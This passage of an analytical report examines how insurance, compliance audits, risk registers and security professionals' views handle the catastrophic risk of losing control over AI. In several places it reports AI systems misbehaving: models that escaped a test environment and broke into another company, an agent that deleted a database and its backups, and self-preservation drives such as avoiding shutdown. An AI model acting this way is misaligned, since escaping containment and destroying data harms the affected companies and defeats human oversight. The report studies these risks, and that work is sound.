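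Insurers have begun to exclude AI from other kinds of policy. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. Other insurers sell cover for AI errors. A company that discovers an exclusion might supervise its AI systems more carefully, since it would have to pay for the damage itself, or it might look for another insurer.

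Insurance works poorly for the biggest disasters, because an insurer can use premiums from a hundred customers to pay one claim, but not a hundred claims at once. Many companies use the same few AI models, so one fault could affect thousands of them together. Lloyd's of London already limits this kind of risk. Since 2023, it has required its cyber insurers to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously damage a country's ability to function. Premiums therefore give companies a reason to prevent ordinary incidents, but hardly any reason to prevent national or global ones.

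Insurers may have little influence over security budgets, as only 5% of respondents to ENISA's survey named insurers' conditions as a driver. But the survey covered mostly large European organisations, and insurers may matter more to smaller companies or in other countries.

### Does compliance make organisations more secure?

In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens and colleagues (2020) looked for security problems that would remain even if an organisation followed a standard perfectly. They audited American standards for tax information, credit card payments and the electricity grid, and found 148 issues. They then asked experts at organisations that used the standards to assess 49 of these issues. The experts confirmed that 36 existed in their own organisations and thought another 10 could plausibly occur elsewhere. Stevens and colleagues also found that standards had no clear process for reporting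 flaws like the one researchers use for software.

The study shows that a clean audit is weak evidence of safety, especially when staff treat the standard as a checklist, which the compliance experts said was common. It doesn't show that the standards made anyone less secure, because an organisation with no standard might have had the same 148 problems and many more.

ENISA's survey gives similar grounds for caution. Although 70% of organisations said that compliance was driving their spending, 28% took more than three months to fix critical flaws in critical systems, and 30% had not tested their security in the past year. The share taking at least a month to install such fixes was 56% in ENISA's 2022 survey and 60% or slightly higher in 2025. This shows no improvement, though the surveys used different samples and NIS2 was still new. *EU cyber scores look healthy* (Zorz, 2026) notes that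 companies that manage IT for others are among the slowest. Their customers may therefore be exposed even if they hold excellent certificates.

Studies of what happens after breaches or changes in the law are more encouraging, though the effects are modest. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared American states before and after they required companies to disclose breaches, and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by about 6%. *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) found that American healthcare organisations had fewer security failures if they invested before an incident rather than after one, but the benefit was smaller when the investment followed outside pressure. Perhaps organisations learn more from problems they have chosen to solve,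 or perhaps those that act voluntarily were more competent to begin with.

The best argument for compliance is that it sets a minimum that even careless organisations have to meet. Among the small and medium-sized companies in ENISA's survey, 63% had not tested their security in the past year and 51% took more than three months to fix critical flaws. It would make little sense to tell those companies to worry less about compliance and more about misaligned AI. Their weaknesses also endanger customers and business partners, and a legal minimum can reduce that risk. Fixing flaws, limiting permissions and keeping logs would also make it harder for an AI agent that went wrong to cause harm.

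Even minimum requirements can draw effort away from threats they don't cover. Half of ENISA's survey respondents counted fixing flaws among the hardest parts of NIS2, and 49% said the same of business continuity. A team struggling with those has little time for threats that no auditor will ask about. It is unclear how much time compliance takes from other work, because the survey measured money and staff numbers rather than hours.

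Loss of control would be hard to add to minimum security requirements because auditors need something they can check. They could check whether a company has tested its procedure for shutting down an AI agent, which many companies haven't done. But there is no accepted test for whether a model would try to avoid being shut down, and most companies using AI couldn't run one on a model they only rent.

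## What happens to a catastrophic risk in a risk register?

A CISO who worried about loss of control over AI could enter it in the company's risk register, which managers use to decide which risks get money and attention. The usual format allows this, but it works best for harms that have happened before, that fall on the organisation itself and that somebody there can reduce. So an AI catastrophe would probably rank near the bottom and might never reach the board.

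### Column by column

The NIST report *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025) gives a template for a cybersecurity risk register. The table shows the template's columns, with the ransomware entry from the report's worked example. Organisations can add or drop columns.

| Column | What goes in it | Ransomware example |
|---|---|---|
| ID | A number for the entry | 2 |
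| Priority | Its rank in the register | 1 |
| Description | What could happen, and with what effect | An outside attacker uses ransomware and the financial systems become unavailable |
| Category | A heading that groups similar risks | System and information integrity |
| Likelihood | The chance that it happens without a further response | 0.9 |
| Impact | How bad it would be | 0.9 |
| Exposure | Likelihood multiplied by impact | 80% (high) |
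| Response type | Accept, transfer, mitigate or avoid | Mitigate |
| Response cost | The estimated price of the response | $3.7 million |
| Response description | What the team will do | Divide up the network and improve backups |
| Owner | The person accountable for the risk | A named employee, with a backup |
| Status | Where things stand | Open |

To choose a response, the team needs to know how much risk the organisation will tolerate. Senior leaders set the risk appetite in broad terms, and managers turn it into narrower limits called risk tolerance. A companion report, *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a global retailer that wants to minimise disruption to its websites. Its regional managers may permit outages of up to four hours for no more than 5% of customers.

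If a risk's exposure is within tolerance, the organisation can accept the risk and only monitor it. Otherwise, it can mitigate the risk with better safeguards, transfer some of the cost to an insurer or another company, or avoid the risk by giving up the activity that creates it.

Each important system has its own register, and risk officers merge these into registers for departments and then for the whole enterprise. At each level, they put the entries on a common scale and decide which ones to pass up. Senior executives pick the most important for a shorter risk profile, which informs the board's decisions. A risk can be dropped at any stage, and Quinn and colleagues also let teams leave risks with very low exposure out of the register from the start.

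At the top level, the single impact column is split into three, for finances, reputation and mission. None covers harm to outsiders, even though the same report defines cybersecurity risk to include harm to individuals, other organisations and the nation. A retailer's risk officer could still count a national disaster as damage to the mission, since the retailer needs customers, but the register would record only the harm to the retailer.

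The report's example of an enterprise register gives the critics some support. The top four of its ten risks are an attack that tricks employees, a leak of intellectual property, a security failure at a business partner, and a failure to comply with regulations. The first three all have a high reputation impact. But the example is fictional, so it illustrates what NIST considers normal rather than what companies actually write.

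### The chatbot leak outranks the catastrophe

Many organisations score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two, a method called a risk matrix. Suppose the hypothetical €200 million firm from earlier uses these bands.

| Score | Likelihood (chance each year) | Impact (loss) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 1% | Below €100,000 |
| 2 | 1% to 5% | €100,000 to €1 million |
| 3 | 5% to 20% | €1 million to €10 million |
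| 4 | 20% to 50% | €10 million to €100 million |
| 5 | Above 50% | Above €100 million |

Suppose a data leak through a firm's chatbot has a 30% chance of happening each year and would cost €4 million, while an AI catastrophe has a 0.1% chance and would cost society €10 trillion. In the risk register, the leak scores 4 for likelihood and 3 for impact, which multiply to 12. The catastrophe scores 1 and 5, which multiply to 5, so it ranks below the leak even though its expected cost to society is more than 8,000 times the leak's expected cost.

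The impact scale stops at 5, which is part of the problem. A €10 trillion loss is 100,000 times the threshold for the top score, but it scores the same as a €101 million lawsuit. The cap is reasonable for the firm's own purposes, since the firm can't lose more than it owns.

Even if the scale had no cap and continued in steps of ten, the catastrophe would score 10 for impact and 10 overall, which is still below the leak. Each step up the impact scale means ten times as much harm but adds only one point, so multiplying the scores is a poor substitute for multiplying the real quantities.

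The lowest likelihood band also hides large differences. Someone who thinks the annual chance of catastrophe is 0.9% and someone who thinks it is one in a million would both enter a 1, though their estimates differ by a factor of 9,000. Even a very worried CISO would struggle to rank the catastrophe first. The Delphi panel's highest estimate, 21.5% over five years, is about 4.7% a year, which scores 2 for likelihood and 10 overall. The catastrophe would rank above the leak only if its chance exceeded 5% a year.

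A register that scores risks in decimals can still rank an AI catastrophe below a stolen computer. In NIST's completed cybersecurity register, the lowest-priority entry is a computer stolen from the reception area, with a likelihood of 0.75, an impact of 0.1 and an exposure of 7.5%. An AI catastrophe with the maximum impact of 1 and a likelihood of 0.001 would have an exposure of 0.1%, which is 75 times lower.

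Risk analysts have long criticized risk matrices. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Louis Anthony Cox (2008) argued that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than a tenth of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Matrices do worst when common events are mild and rare ones are severe, and in those cases they can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. A data leak and an AI catastrophe are an extreme case of this pattern.

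Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel studied risk matrices in the oil and gas industry in *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* and found that rankings can depend on arbitrary design choices, such as whether 5 is the worst score or the best. If the firm reverses its scales so that 1 is worst, the leak scores 2 × 3 = 6 and the catastrophe 5 × 1 = 5. Lower scores are now worse, so the catastrophe moves above the leak, though neither risk has changed.

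Matrices take little effort to use and are easy to explain, which matters a lot in an overloaded security team. They may also lead the firm to a sensible decision here, because it can do far more about leaks than about the catastrophe. But that isn't why the matrix ranks leaks higher, since neither score measures the firm's influence over a risk. A frontier developer, which can do more about the catastrophe, would get the same ranking from the same matrix and could be badly misled.

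### Can better numbers settle the matter?

Quinn and colleagues prefer quantitative methods when suitable data are available. The best-known method in cybersecurity is Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), which estimates how often a loss will happen and how much each one will cost. The frequency depends on how often attacks happen and how often they succeed. The cost includes the immediate damage and later effects, such as fines and lost customers. Analysts usually enter ranges and run thousands of simulations to estimate the probability of losses of different sizes. Staff and members of the FAIR Institute, which promotes the method, commented on both NIST reports.

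The companion report makes a similar calculation for a health system with about 12,000 records. Analysts estimate a 70% chance that a known group of attackers would target it and a 30% chance that the attack would succeed, or 21% overall. A successful attack would cost $1.3 million if it destroyed the data and $2.5 million if it exposed them, so the expected loss is between $273,000 and $525,000. A finance director can compare those figures with the price of better backups.

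These methods remove the cap on impact and the crude likelihood bands, but they still need a probability. Quinn and colleagues recommend estimating it from past events. A company that worries about power cuts, for example, can ask its electricity supplier how often they have happened. They warn that without supporting data, some methods of risk analysis "amount to little more than a guess", but there is no data on how often AI causes societal collapse.

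The same report accepts expert judgement when data is lacking. In one example, a company polls its security leaders using the Delphi method, and they put the chance of an attack on the payroll system at between 50% and 70%. The company uses 60%. A midpoint works well enough when the experts nearly agree, but it would mean much less for human extinction, where Kauk reported estimates from 0% to 70%.

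Experts on cyberattacks can also learn from their mistakes. Quinn and colleagues advise organisations to compare forecasts with what happened and give more weight to the most accurate forecasters. This is hardly possible for a catastrophe that can happen only once. An organisation could check how well forecasters predicted smaller AI incidents, but those who did well may still be wrong about extinction.

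The companion report quotes the Open Group, the standards body behind a version of FAIR, as arguing that executives can't set priorities if they know only that something is possible. Someone rolling two dice can't predict the result, but it still helps to know that the chance of a double six is one in 36. With AI, people disagree about the basic assumptions needed to calculate such odds.

Suppose one adviser tells the €200 million firm that the annual chance of catastrophe is 0.001%, and another says 1%. The firm's own expected loss from the catastrophe is then either €2,000 or €2 million a year, compared with €1.2 million for the leak. The catastrophe ranks above the leak if its annual chance exceeds 0.6%, so the ranking depends on which adviser the firm believes. A quantitative method makes this dependence obvious, but the matrix can hide it by giving the catastrophe a score of 1.

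The firm doesn't have to choose between the two probabilities. A sensitivity analysis tests which uncertain assumption affects the result most, and here it is how much the firm's spending would change the risk. In the earlier example, the spending changed the risk too little to be worthwhile at either probability. The dispute matters far more to governments and frontier developers.

### An entry with no owner and nothing to do

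If the retailer's CISO enters the catastrophe anyway, the first problem is how to describe it. Quinn and colleagues complain about people who say only that they are worried about floods. They want a cause and an effect, such as a hurricane that floods the data centre, damages file servers and costs the business revenue, and "AI might kill everyone" does not meet that requirement.

A better entry might read: "If a widely used AI model starts to pursue aims that its developer did not intend, our database agent could delete or leak records, and we could lose the ability to take orders." A security team could act on that entry. But as the description becomes more precise, its focus shifts from society to the retailer's own agent.

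The entry also needs an owner. The CISO is an obvious candidate, but may not want to be accountable for preventing human extinction. An owner doesn't necessarily need control over the risk, though. In NIST's example, the head of sales can't abolish tariffs but owns the risk that they will reduce revenue. The response is to increase marketing and keep prices competitive. Similarly, someone at the retailer could own the risk that it suddenly has to stop using an AI model. They could prepare a way to keep trading without the model, but nobody there could do much to prepare the company for human extinction.

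Next, the CISO has to choose a response.

- **Mitigate.** The retailer can limit its agents' permissions and test that it can stop them. This protects the retailer and may protect its neighbours, but it barely changes the global risk.
- **Transfer.** An insurer can't pay for the collapse of the economy it depends on.
- **Avoid.** The retailer could stop using AI. This would be expensive, and its competitors would carry on.
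- **Accept.** The retailer can leave the risk as it is and monitor it.

The board could declare that it has no tolerance for a catastrophe. The retailer would then have to give up AI or keep spending on safeguards that don't bring the risk within the limit. Quinn and colleagues allow managers to revisit the tolerance in such cases, so the retailer would most likely accept the risk after all. "Accept" is a strange word for this, since most of the people exposed to the risk have no connection with the retailer and never agreed to it.

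Accepting the risk may well be right for a retailer, but somebody then has to monitor it. NIST's template has no column for a review date, which belongs in a separate, more detailed record. Even with a date, the reviewer needs something to check. The team can count attempted break-ins for ransomware, but for loss of control it might be more useful to review the entry after particular events, such as a developer's report that a model had evaded shutdown outside a test. Without a date or a trigger, the entry could stay open for years unread. NIST also suggests an annual review to archive risks that no longer matter to the organisation, and an entry that nobody can act on would be easy to archive.

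Security teams can still raise the risk of a disaster that would affect all of society. Quinn and colleagues discuss the 2003 blackout in north-eastern America and the 2008 banking crisis, and say that organisations must track risks that arise from their dependence on one another. Thousands of companies relying on the same AI model would create such a risk. Senior risk officials can also apply their own judgement of likelihood and impact when they merge the registers. A chief risk officer who took such a disaster seriously could therefore keep reporting it to the board, but would have to overrule the scores.

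### The register for Claude Mythos

In April 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance, the training organisation SANS and others issued a guide for CISOs that included a draft risk register. The guide followed Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Cloud Security Alliance published the final version, *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* (2026), on 1 May. It still labels the register a draft and has the same 13 risks, with the same split between severity levels.

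| Severity | What the risk concerns |
|---|---|
| Critical | Attackers use AI to find and exploit flaws at machine speed |
| Critical | Defenders use too little AI to keep up |
| Critical | AI agents with broad access fall outside existing safeguards |
| Critical | Teams detect and respond to attacks too slowly |
| Critical | Leaders make decisions using outdated measures of risk |
| High | The organisation doesn't know about all its systems and agents |
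| High | Developers release code without an AI-assisted security check |
| High | Intruders can move easily through the network |
| High | The team can't find and fix flaws continuously |
| High | Information about threats arrives too late |
| High | Slow approvals delay new defences |
| High | Regulators or courts expect more, creating legal liability |
| Medium | Hype and confusion stop teams from acting |

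No row describes a society-wide loss of control over AI. The register classes only the first row as a threat. The other twelve are weaknesses in the organisation's skills, systems or management, which a security team could realistically fix. Every row points to at least one recommended action, so a risk that a CISO can do nothing about would not fit in a list like this.

The register also leaves out several of NIST's columns, including likelihood, impact and owner. Its severity ratings seem to depend mainly on urgency. In the action plan, "critical" means immediate exposure and "high" means significant exposure within 45 days. The longest fixed deadline is twelve months, and the Cloud Security Alliance advises CISOs to treat long-term goals as at most a quarter away. Under those definitions, a catastrophe that might happen in 2030 would not be rated even "high", regardless of how many people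 it could kill.

Compliance is on the list but doesn't dominate it. According to the row on legal liability, once AI can cheaply find many more flaws, a court may consider an organisation negligent for not having used it. The row also includes duties under the EU's AI Act from August 2026, most of which the EU has since postponed. Eleven of the other twelve rows are mainly about attacks or the organisation's ability to withstand them, which doesn't fit well with the complaint that security teams focus on compliance and reputation.

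Two of the critical risks conflict. One is that security teams don't use enough AI, and the action plan calls for making AI agents a standard part of every security function. The other is that these agents have privileged access and are insecure by default. To reconcile the two, the plan calls for limits on what an agent can reach and how much damage it can do, and a way for people to override it, before teams use it near important systems. An AI safety researcher would approve of all three precautions, but might be uneasy about how quickly companies are supposed to adopt the agents.

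The register comes closest to mentioning misaligned AI in its row on finding and fixing flaws, which lists the code for "rogue agents" from OWASP's list of risks for AI agents. The row's description covers only software flaws, and a busy CISO is unlikely to look up the code.

This register is somewhat better evidence than the surveys are that security leaders don't treat loss of control as their problem. It wasn't limited to someone else's list of answers, and it responded to an advance in AI that had alarmed many people. But it was written quickly for CISOs who needed a plan for the next 90 days. Someone could believe that AI might kill everyone and still leave that risk out of such a document.

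### A register for a whole country

Governments keep risk registers too, and theirs are supposed to cover harm to everybody. The UK's *National Risk Register* is the public version of a classified assessment. In the 2023 edition, officials judged the harm from each scenario by its effects on the country, including deaths, economic damage and disruption to essential services. Each risk, including a pandemic, has a lead government department that is responsible for it.

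The British register also uses a matrix with five levels each for likelihood and impact, and it has some of the same faults. Its lowest likelihood band covers everything below 0.2%. Its top impact level begins at just over 1,000 deaths. That threshold is much higher than a company's, but a disaster that killed 1,100 people would still get the same rating for deaths as one that killed most of the population.

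The 2023 edition mentioned AI but gave it no scenario or score of its own. Officials treated it as a chronic risk, meaning a continuing problem that makes other emergencies more likely or more serious. They said AI could, for example, cause harmful misinformation and reduce economic competitiveness. In 2025, the government moved chronic risks to a separate publication. The classified assessment may say more about AI.

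Loss of control belongs much more naturally in a national register than in a retailer's, because the government can pass laws, fund research and inspect developers, which a CISO can't. But officials would still have to agree on a scenario and a probability, and they have no more past catastrophes to learn from than the retailer does.

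## Do security professionals doubt the catastrophic claims, or is the problem outside their job?

A CISO might leave loss of control over AI out of the company's plans because the idea seems far-fetched, or because their job is to protect something else. Both explanations are probably partly right. Several well-known security experts doubt that AI will cause human extinction, though they still expect it to do serious harm. Ordinary security staff could be convinced of the catastrophic risks and still not raise them because they fall outside the job, but the direct evidence for this is a few anecdotes, some from people who sell training.

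### How to tell the two apart

Watching security professionals at work won't show whether they doubt the catastrophic claims or see the problem as outside their job. Spending on AI safety made so little financial sense for the €200 million firm that a CISO who was sure of the danger would probably set the same budget as one who thought it was nonsense. Their difference in belief should be visible outside their work.

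| Test | If they doubt the claims | If the problem is outside their job |
|---|---|---|
| Ask them privately how likely loss of control is | Very low estimates | Estimates like those of other well-informed people |
| Make them responsible for it and give them a budget | They do the minimum | They start work |
| Show them strong new evidence of danger | Some change their minds | Many already agreed, and their work stays the same |
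| Ask whether governments should act | They see little need | Many say yes |

The surveys of security leaders included no questions about whether they doubt the catastrophic claims or see the problem as outside their job. Some people will fit neither explanation because they have never thought about the subject. The two explanations can also reinforce each other, since someone who can do nothing about a claim at work has little reason to check whether it is true.

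### Evidence that it is outside the job

Jarrah, a pseudonymous commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, talked to the CISO of a large technology company about the damage a leak from an AI start-up could do to the world. The CISO suggested that AI developers buy cyber insurance. Jarrah objected that insurance would not stop a foreign government from brainwashing its citizens with a language model. The CISO first replied that nobody could sue the developer over that, then agreed that insurance would not prevent it.

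Jarrah thought the CISO was unused to considering risks beyond a company's success and survival, not callous. The CISO's quick agreement seems to reflect a narrow job more than disbelief. But this is a second-hand account of one conversation. That conversation was about misuse by a government, and someone could accept that danger and still find misaligned AI absurd.

In Jarrah's other story, a company with altruistic goals hired security contractors and told them it wanted to protect its mission rather than its sales. The contractors still wrote policies telling staff not to be the reason the company lost a sale. Jarrah had some sympathy for them, because many companies only pretend to care about their mission more than money. If the story is typical, security professionals can keep a narrow view of their job even when a client clearly asks them to take a wider one.

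Harriet Farlow noticed a similar gap. She was an acting technical director in the AI Hub of the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, and in 2023 founded Mileva Security Labs, which sells training and consulting on AI security. She recalls in UNSW BusinessThink's *Harriet Farlow’s AI cybersecurity journey to startup leadership* that national security officials took AI security extremely seriously in 2022, while most private organisations she spoke to at conferences had never heard of it. The only evidence she could have shown them was classified. Many potential clients now tell her that they use Microsoft, so Microsoft is responsible for their security.

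That reply is about who is responsible, not about whether AI is dangerous, so it supports the second explanation. But Farlow was talking mainly about attackers who target AI systems, and a company that had never heard of those attacks probably had no view on loss of control either. Farlow's own company also earns money when organisations decide they know too little about AI.

People often cite two causes besides the limits of the job. The first is fatigue, because vendors have sold security teams supposedly revolutionary AI products for more than a decade, many of the products did little, and staff learned to ignore large claims about AI. This is a form of disbelief, but in salespeople more than in any particular argument about misaligned AI. The second is that people in security and people who work on catastrophic AI risk read different websites and go to different conferences, so security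 staff seldom see the arguments in a form they would recognise.

Trainers sometimes say that cynical participants finish a course on AI security alarmed about AI safety. But these trainers sell such courses, and they are describing customers who chose to attend or were sent by their employers, at the moment when participants are most likely to be enthusiastic. The claim would be more convincing if someone had checked six months later whether the participants were still alarmed. If it is true, it counts against the idea that security staff already share these worries and simply have other duties, because the course changed what participants believed but not what their jobs required.

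The gap between the fields also seems to be shrinking. In September, the trade publication SecurityWeek ran the Associated Press's *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios That Researchers Say Could Put Humanity at Risk* (2026). In August, security leaders from Google and Anthropic spoke on the main stage of the hacker conference DEF CON about the release of AI models that help both attackers and defenders, according to AI Village's *Navigating the future of Dual-Use AI at DEFCON 34*. The panel focused on keeping defenders ahead, not on losing control of AI. Still, a security professional who followed the trade press in autumn 2026 would almost certainly have seen the argument about extinction.

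### What well-known security experts believe

The argument over catastrophic AI risk intensified in September 2026. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) traces this to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic and accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%.

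Security experts mostly responded to the catastrophic claims by turning to problems they could act on. Those in Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* argued that the recorded incidents called for tighter oversight, not panic. In *AI Security Risks*, Brenner (2026) asked experts to separate credible threats from speculation and to name the safeguards that autonomous systems need now. Neither response rules out catastrophe, and an expert could give the same advice whether they put the chance of extinction at 0.01% or 10%.

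Rob T. Lee, a specialist in digital forensics, was more openly doubtful. In *Secure What Is Already Here*, Lee (2026) proposed testing whether people believe the numbers by asking "who is cashing out their IRAs?" Lee's point is that people who expected the world to end would spend the savings in these American retirement accounts.

Lee's test is too strict for someone who puts the chance of doom at 10%, because they still see a 90% chance of needing the money. Americans who withdraw retirement savings before age 59½ also usually pay a 10% penalty on top of income tax, so cashing out could easily cost more than it gained. The test would catch insincere people who say doom is nearly certain, but it can't show that Hubinger is insincere.

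Lee still thinks the subject deserves the profession's attention. The article's subtitle says the doom scenarios deserve an investigation, and Lee complained that nobody from cybersecurity, forensics or incident response was in the room when AI researchers briefed US senators on the danger. The complaint suggests that Lee sees the problem as part of the profession's job. Lee did want to bring the discussion back to "the work in front of us", but that suggests a dispute about priorities more than about whose job it is.

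Bruce Schneier, a security technologist who teaches public policy at Harvard, has written about AI risk for years. He doesn't run a company's security team, so the limits of that job can't explain his views. In a 2018 book, he wrote that he was "less worried about AI" and thought fear of it was more a reflection of society than a sign of the future.

In May 2023, Schneier signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The press coverage surprised him. "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction," he wrote days later in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*. He had taken the statement to mean that AI, like the other two, was "a risk worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over". He thought matching the effort spent on future pandemics was a very low bar.

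Schneier's signature suggested that he believed in extinction from AI, an impression he corrected in a post. The same post still says that people should worry about catastrophic risks from AI and robots, because these systems affect the physical world and are vulnerable to "class breaks", in which one attack works against every system of the same kind.

Schneier and others were fairly relaxed about AI-assisted hacking as late as 2025. "I'm not worried," he said in Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*. Early attempts to have AI break into a network on its own had gone poorly. He expected AI to get better at attacking, but thought that tools for finding software flaws would eventually help defenders more than attackers, though the interim could be frightening. Juraj Jánošík, head of AI at the security company ESET, said that "we are far from a standalone AI model" that could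 act without a human giving it a purpose.

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into another AI company. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) called it the warning shot that defenders had feared. Jánošík was still right in a narrow sense, because people had given the models a task, although nobody had asked them to attack that company.

Schneier calls this "genie behaviour", in which an AI system does what people ask in a way they neither expect nor want. His *Essays* (2026) give other examples, including one that closely resembles the case of the retailer's agent that deleted customer records, but with a worse outcome. In April 2026, an AI agent ran into a problem during a routine task and deleted a company's database and all of its backups.

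By November, Schneier was treating hacking by AI systems on their own, without malice, as a serious threat. In *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* (2026), he calls it potentially the most destabilising kind of AI hacking. A few years earlier, he had described it as mostly science fiction, though "not stupid science fiction".

This is close to what AI safety researchers mean by misaligned AI, but Schneier disagrees with many of them about what to do. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), he argues that attempts to control AI, including mandatory kill switches, export controls and a pause in research, are futile because most rules apply in one country and people can run open models on their own computers. He also thinks American developers are at most a few months ahead. He would rather give defenders the best AI available.

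A security professional can believe in the danger and feel some responsibility for addressing it, yet still ignore AI safety proposals because they seem hopeless. Schneier's argument that these proposals are futile is strongest for hacking skills that cheaper models soon copy. It is weaker for a future system that only a handful of companies could afford to build, since a few governments might be able to stop or inspect all of those companies.

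Schneier, Lee and the others are public figures who write essays. Their views show that some informed people in the profession doubt the extinction claims, but not how common that doubt is among staff who do routine work such as installing updates.

### Disasters that did not arrive

Security professionals have heard predictions of catastrophe before. Since the 1990s, American officials and commentators have warned of an "electronic Pearl Harbor", a surprise attack through computer networks that would cripple the country. In *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (2013), the communication scholar Sean Lawson compared such imagined attacks with research on real blackouts, natural disasters and wartime bombing. He argued that people and infrastructure had usually proved more resilient than the scenarios assumed.

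Past cyberattacks have also done less financial damage than the warnings describe. John Halstead, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, told Transformer that NotPetya, possibly the costliest cyberattack in history, did $10 billion of damage, and that other very large attacks usually cost hundreds of millions. The Delphi study's threshold for a catastrophe was more than $100 billion. An expert who judges by past attacks will therefore expect, usually correctly, that the next one will fall far short of a catastrophe.

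Commercial exaggeration has probably made security professionals more suspicious of catastrophic claims. The profession has a standard abbreviation for scare tactics, FUD (fear, uncertainty and doubt), and Brenner used it in the headline of the article about extinction warnings. A CISO who hears every week that a new product will prevent the next disaster learns to ask who profits from the warning. AI developers invite the same question when they describe their own products as powerful enough to end the world.

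Asking who profits from a warning is a good habit for anyone with a limited budget, but it tests the speaker's motives rather than the claim. Vendors also make money from warnings about ransomware, which is a real danger.

How much the earlier false alarms should count depends on why the predicted disasters didn't happen. If attackers lacked the skill, the record is becoming less useful, because AI can supply some of that skill. If they lacked a motive, the record is still some evidence about human attackers, but little evidence about an AI system that causes harm while pursuing some other goal. If the systems were resilient, the record is more reassuring, because engineers can restore a power supply whether a person or a machine cut it off, at least if the machine doesn't keep interfering with the repairs.

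Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, argued the opposite in the same Transformer article. She said that nobody has used systems like these in this way before, so there is no database of past losses, and people may feel safer than they are. She is right that the record can't rule out a new kind of disaster, but the same is true of every unprecedented danger, including imaginary ones. Her argument is therefore a reason to investigate the risk, but not to expect the worst.

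### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics object to talk of extinction even if they grant it might be possible. In 2023, the philosopher Seth Lazar, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that most signatories of the extinction statement probably thought runaway AI was a long way off. If so, they wrote, people should give more weight to urgent risks. They said existing systems were already causing concentrated harm, would worsen inequality, and would undermine freedom in the hands of power-hungry governments and unscrupulous companies. Schneier quoted them with approval.

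In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball goes further and says the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story. Franzen, a technology journalist, worries less about AI killing everyone than about people using it to oppress, hurt and kill each other. In *I Want Better Reporting on AI Genie Behavior* (2026), Schneier objects to headlines about AI "going rogue", which he says deflect responsibility from the people who gave the instructions, often the AI companies.

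Most of these critics aren't security professionals, but their argument applies well to security teams. A team has a fixed number of hours, so if a hospital's security team spends an afternoon discussing extinction, it has less time to patch the hospital's servers. The trade-off is less clear for society as a whole. Governments can employ separate groups to work on discrimination and loss of control, and some measures, such as independent inspection of AI developers, could help with both.

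The argument from urgency also depends on timing. In 2023, Lazar and colleagues assumed that runaway AI would need a significant scientific advance that nobody could yet foresee. AI systems have since become far more capable, and some have attacked companies without anyone asking them to. This weakens the case for treating loss of control as a concern for a later decade, though it doesn't show that extinction is close.

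Schneier's point about responsibility is harder to dismiss. If a developer turns off a model's safeguards and the model then attacks somebody, calling it "rogue AI" conveniently shifts blame away from the developer. A security team would normally ask who gave the system access and why nobody stopped it. Those questions also matter to anyone who takes misaligned AI seriously, because people need to be accountable for a system whose behaviour they can't fully predict.

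### Are the doubters simply less informed?

AI safety researchers sometimes suspect that sceptics haven't read the arguments. Severin Field tested a version of this idea on AI experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 took part. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

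Respondents rated how well they knew various concepts. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things along the way, such as avoiding being switched off. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. They also rated their agreement with nine statements, including these:

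| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AI better than the best human scientists is too far away to worry about | 42% |
| People can always just turn off AI systems that behave badly | 35% |

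The first and third statements come close to measuring duty and belief separately. If 77% agreed with one and 43% with the other, at least 20% must have thought both that the risks were overstated and that researchers should still be concerned about them.

The experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people, 15% thought that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Only about 26 people knew the term, so the 15% represents roughly four people, and the size of the gap is uncertain. Experts more familiar with instrumental convergence also tended to be less likely to believe that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, which means familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

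Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. The correlation between familiarity and concern can't establish this, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it and learn the vocabulary. Safety researchers, who know the terms and worry about the risks, could also produce much of the correlation by themselves. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from an AI safety fellowship that also funded the study, and people who dismiss the subject seldom apply for such a fellowship.

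Field also ran a small experiment, which is a better test of cause and effect. Each participant read one of four texts, assigned at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Participants then rated the nine statements again. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance.

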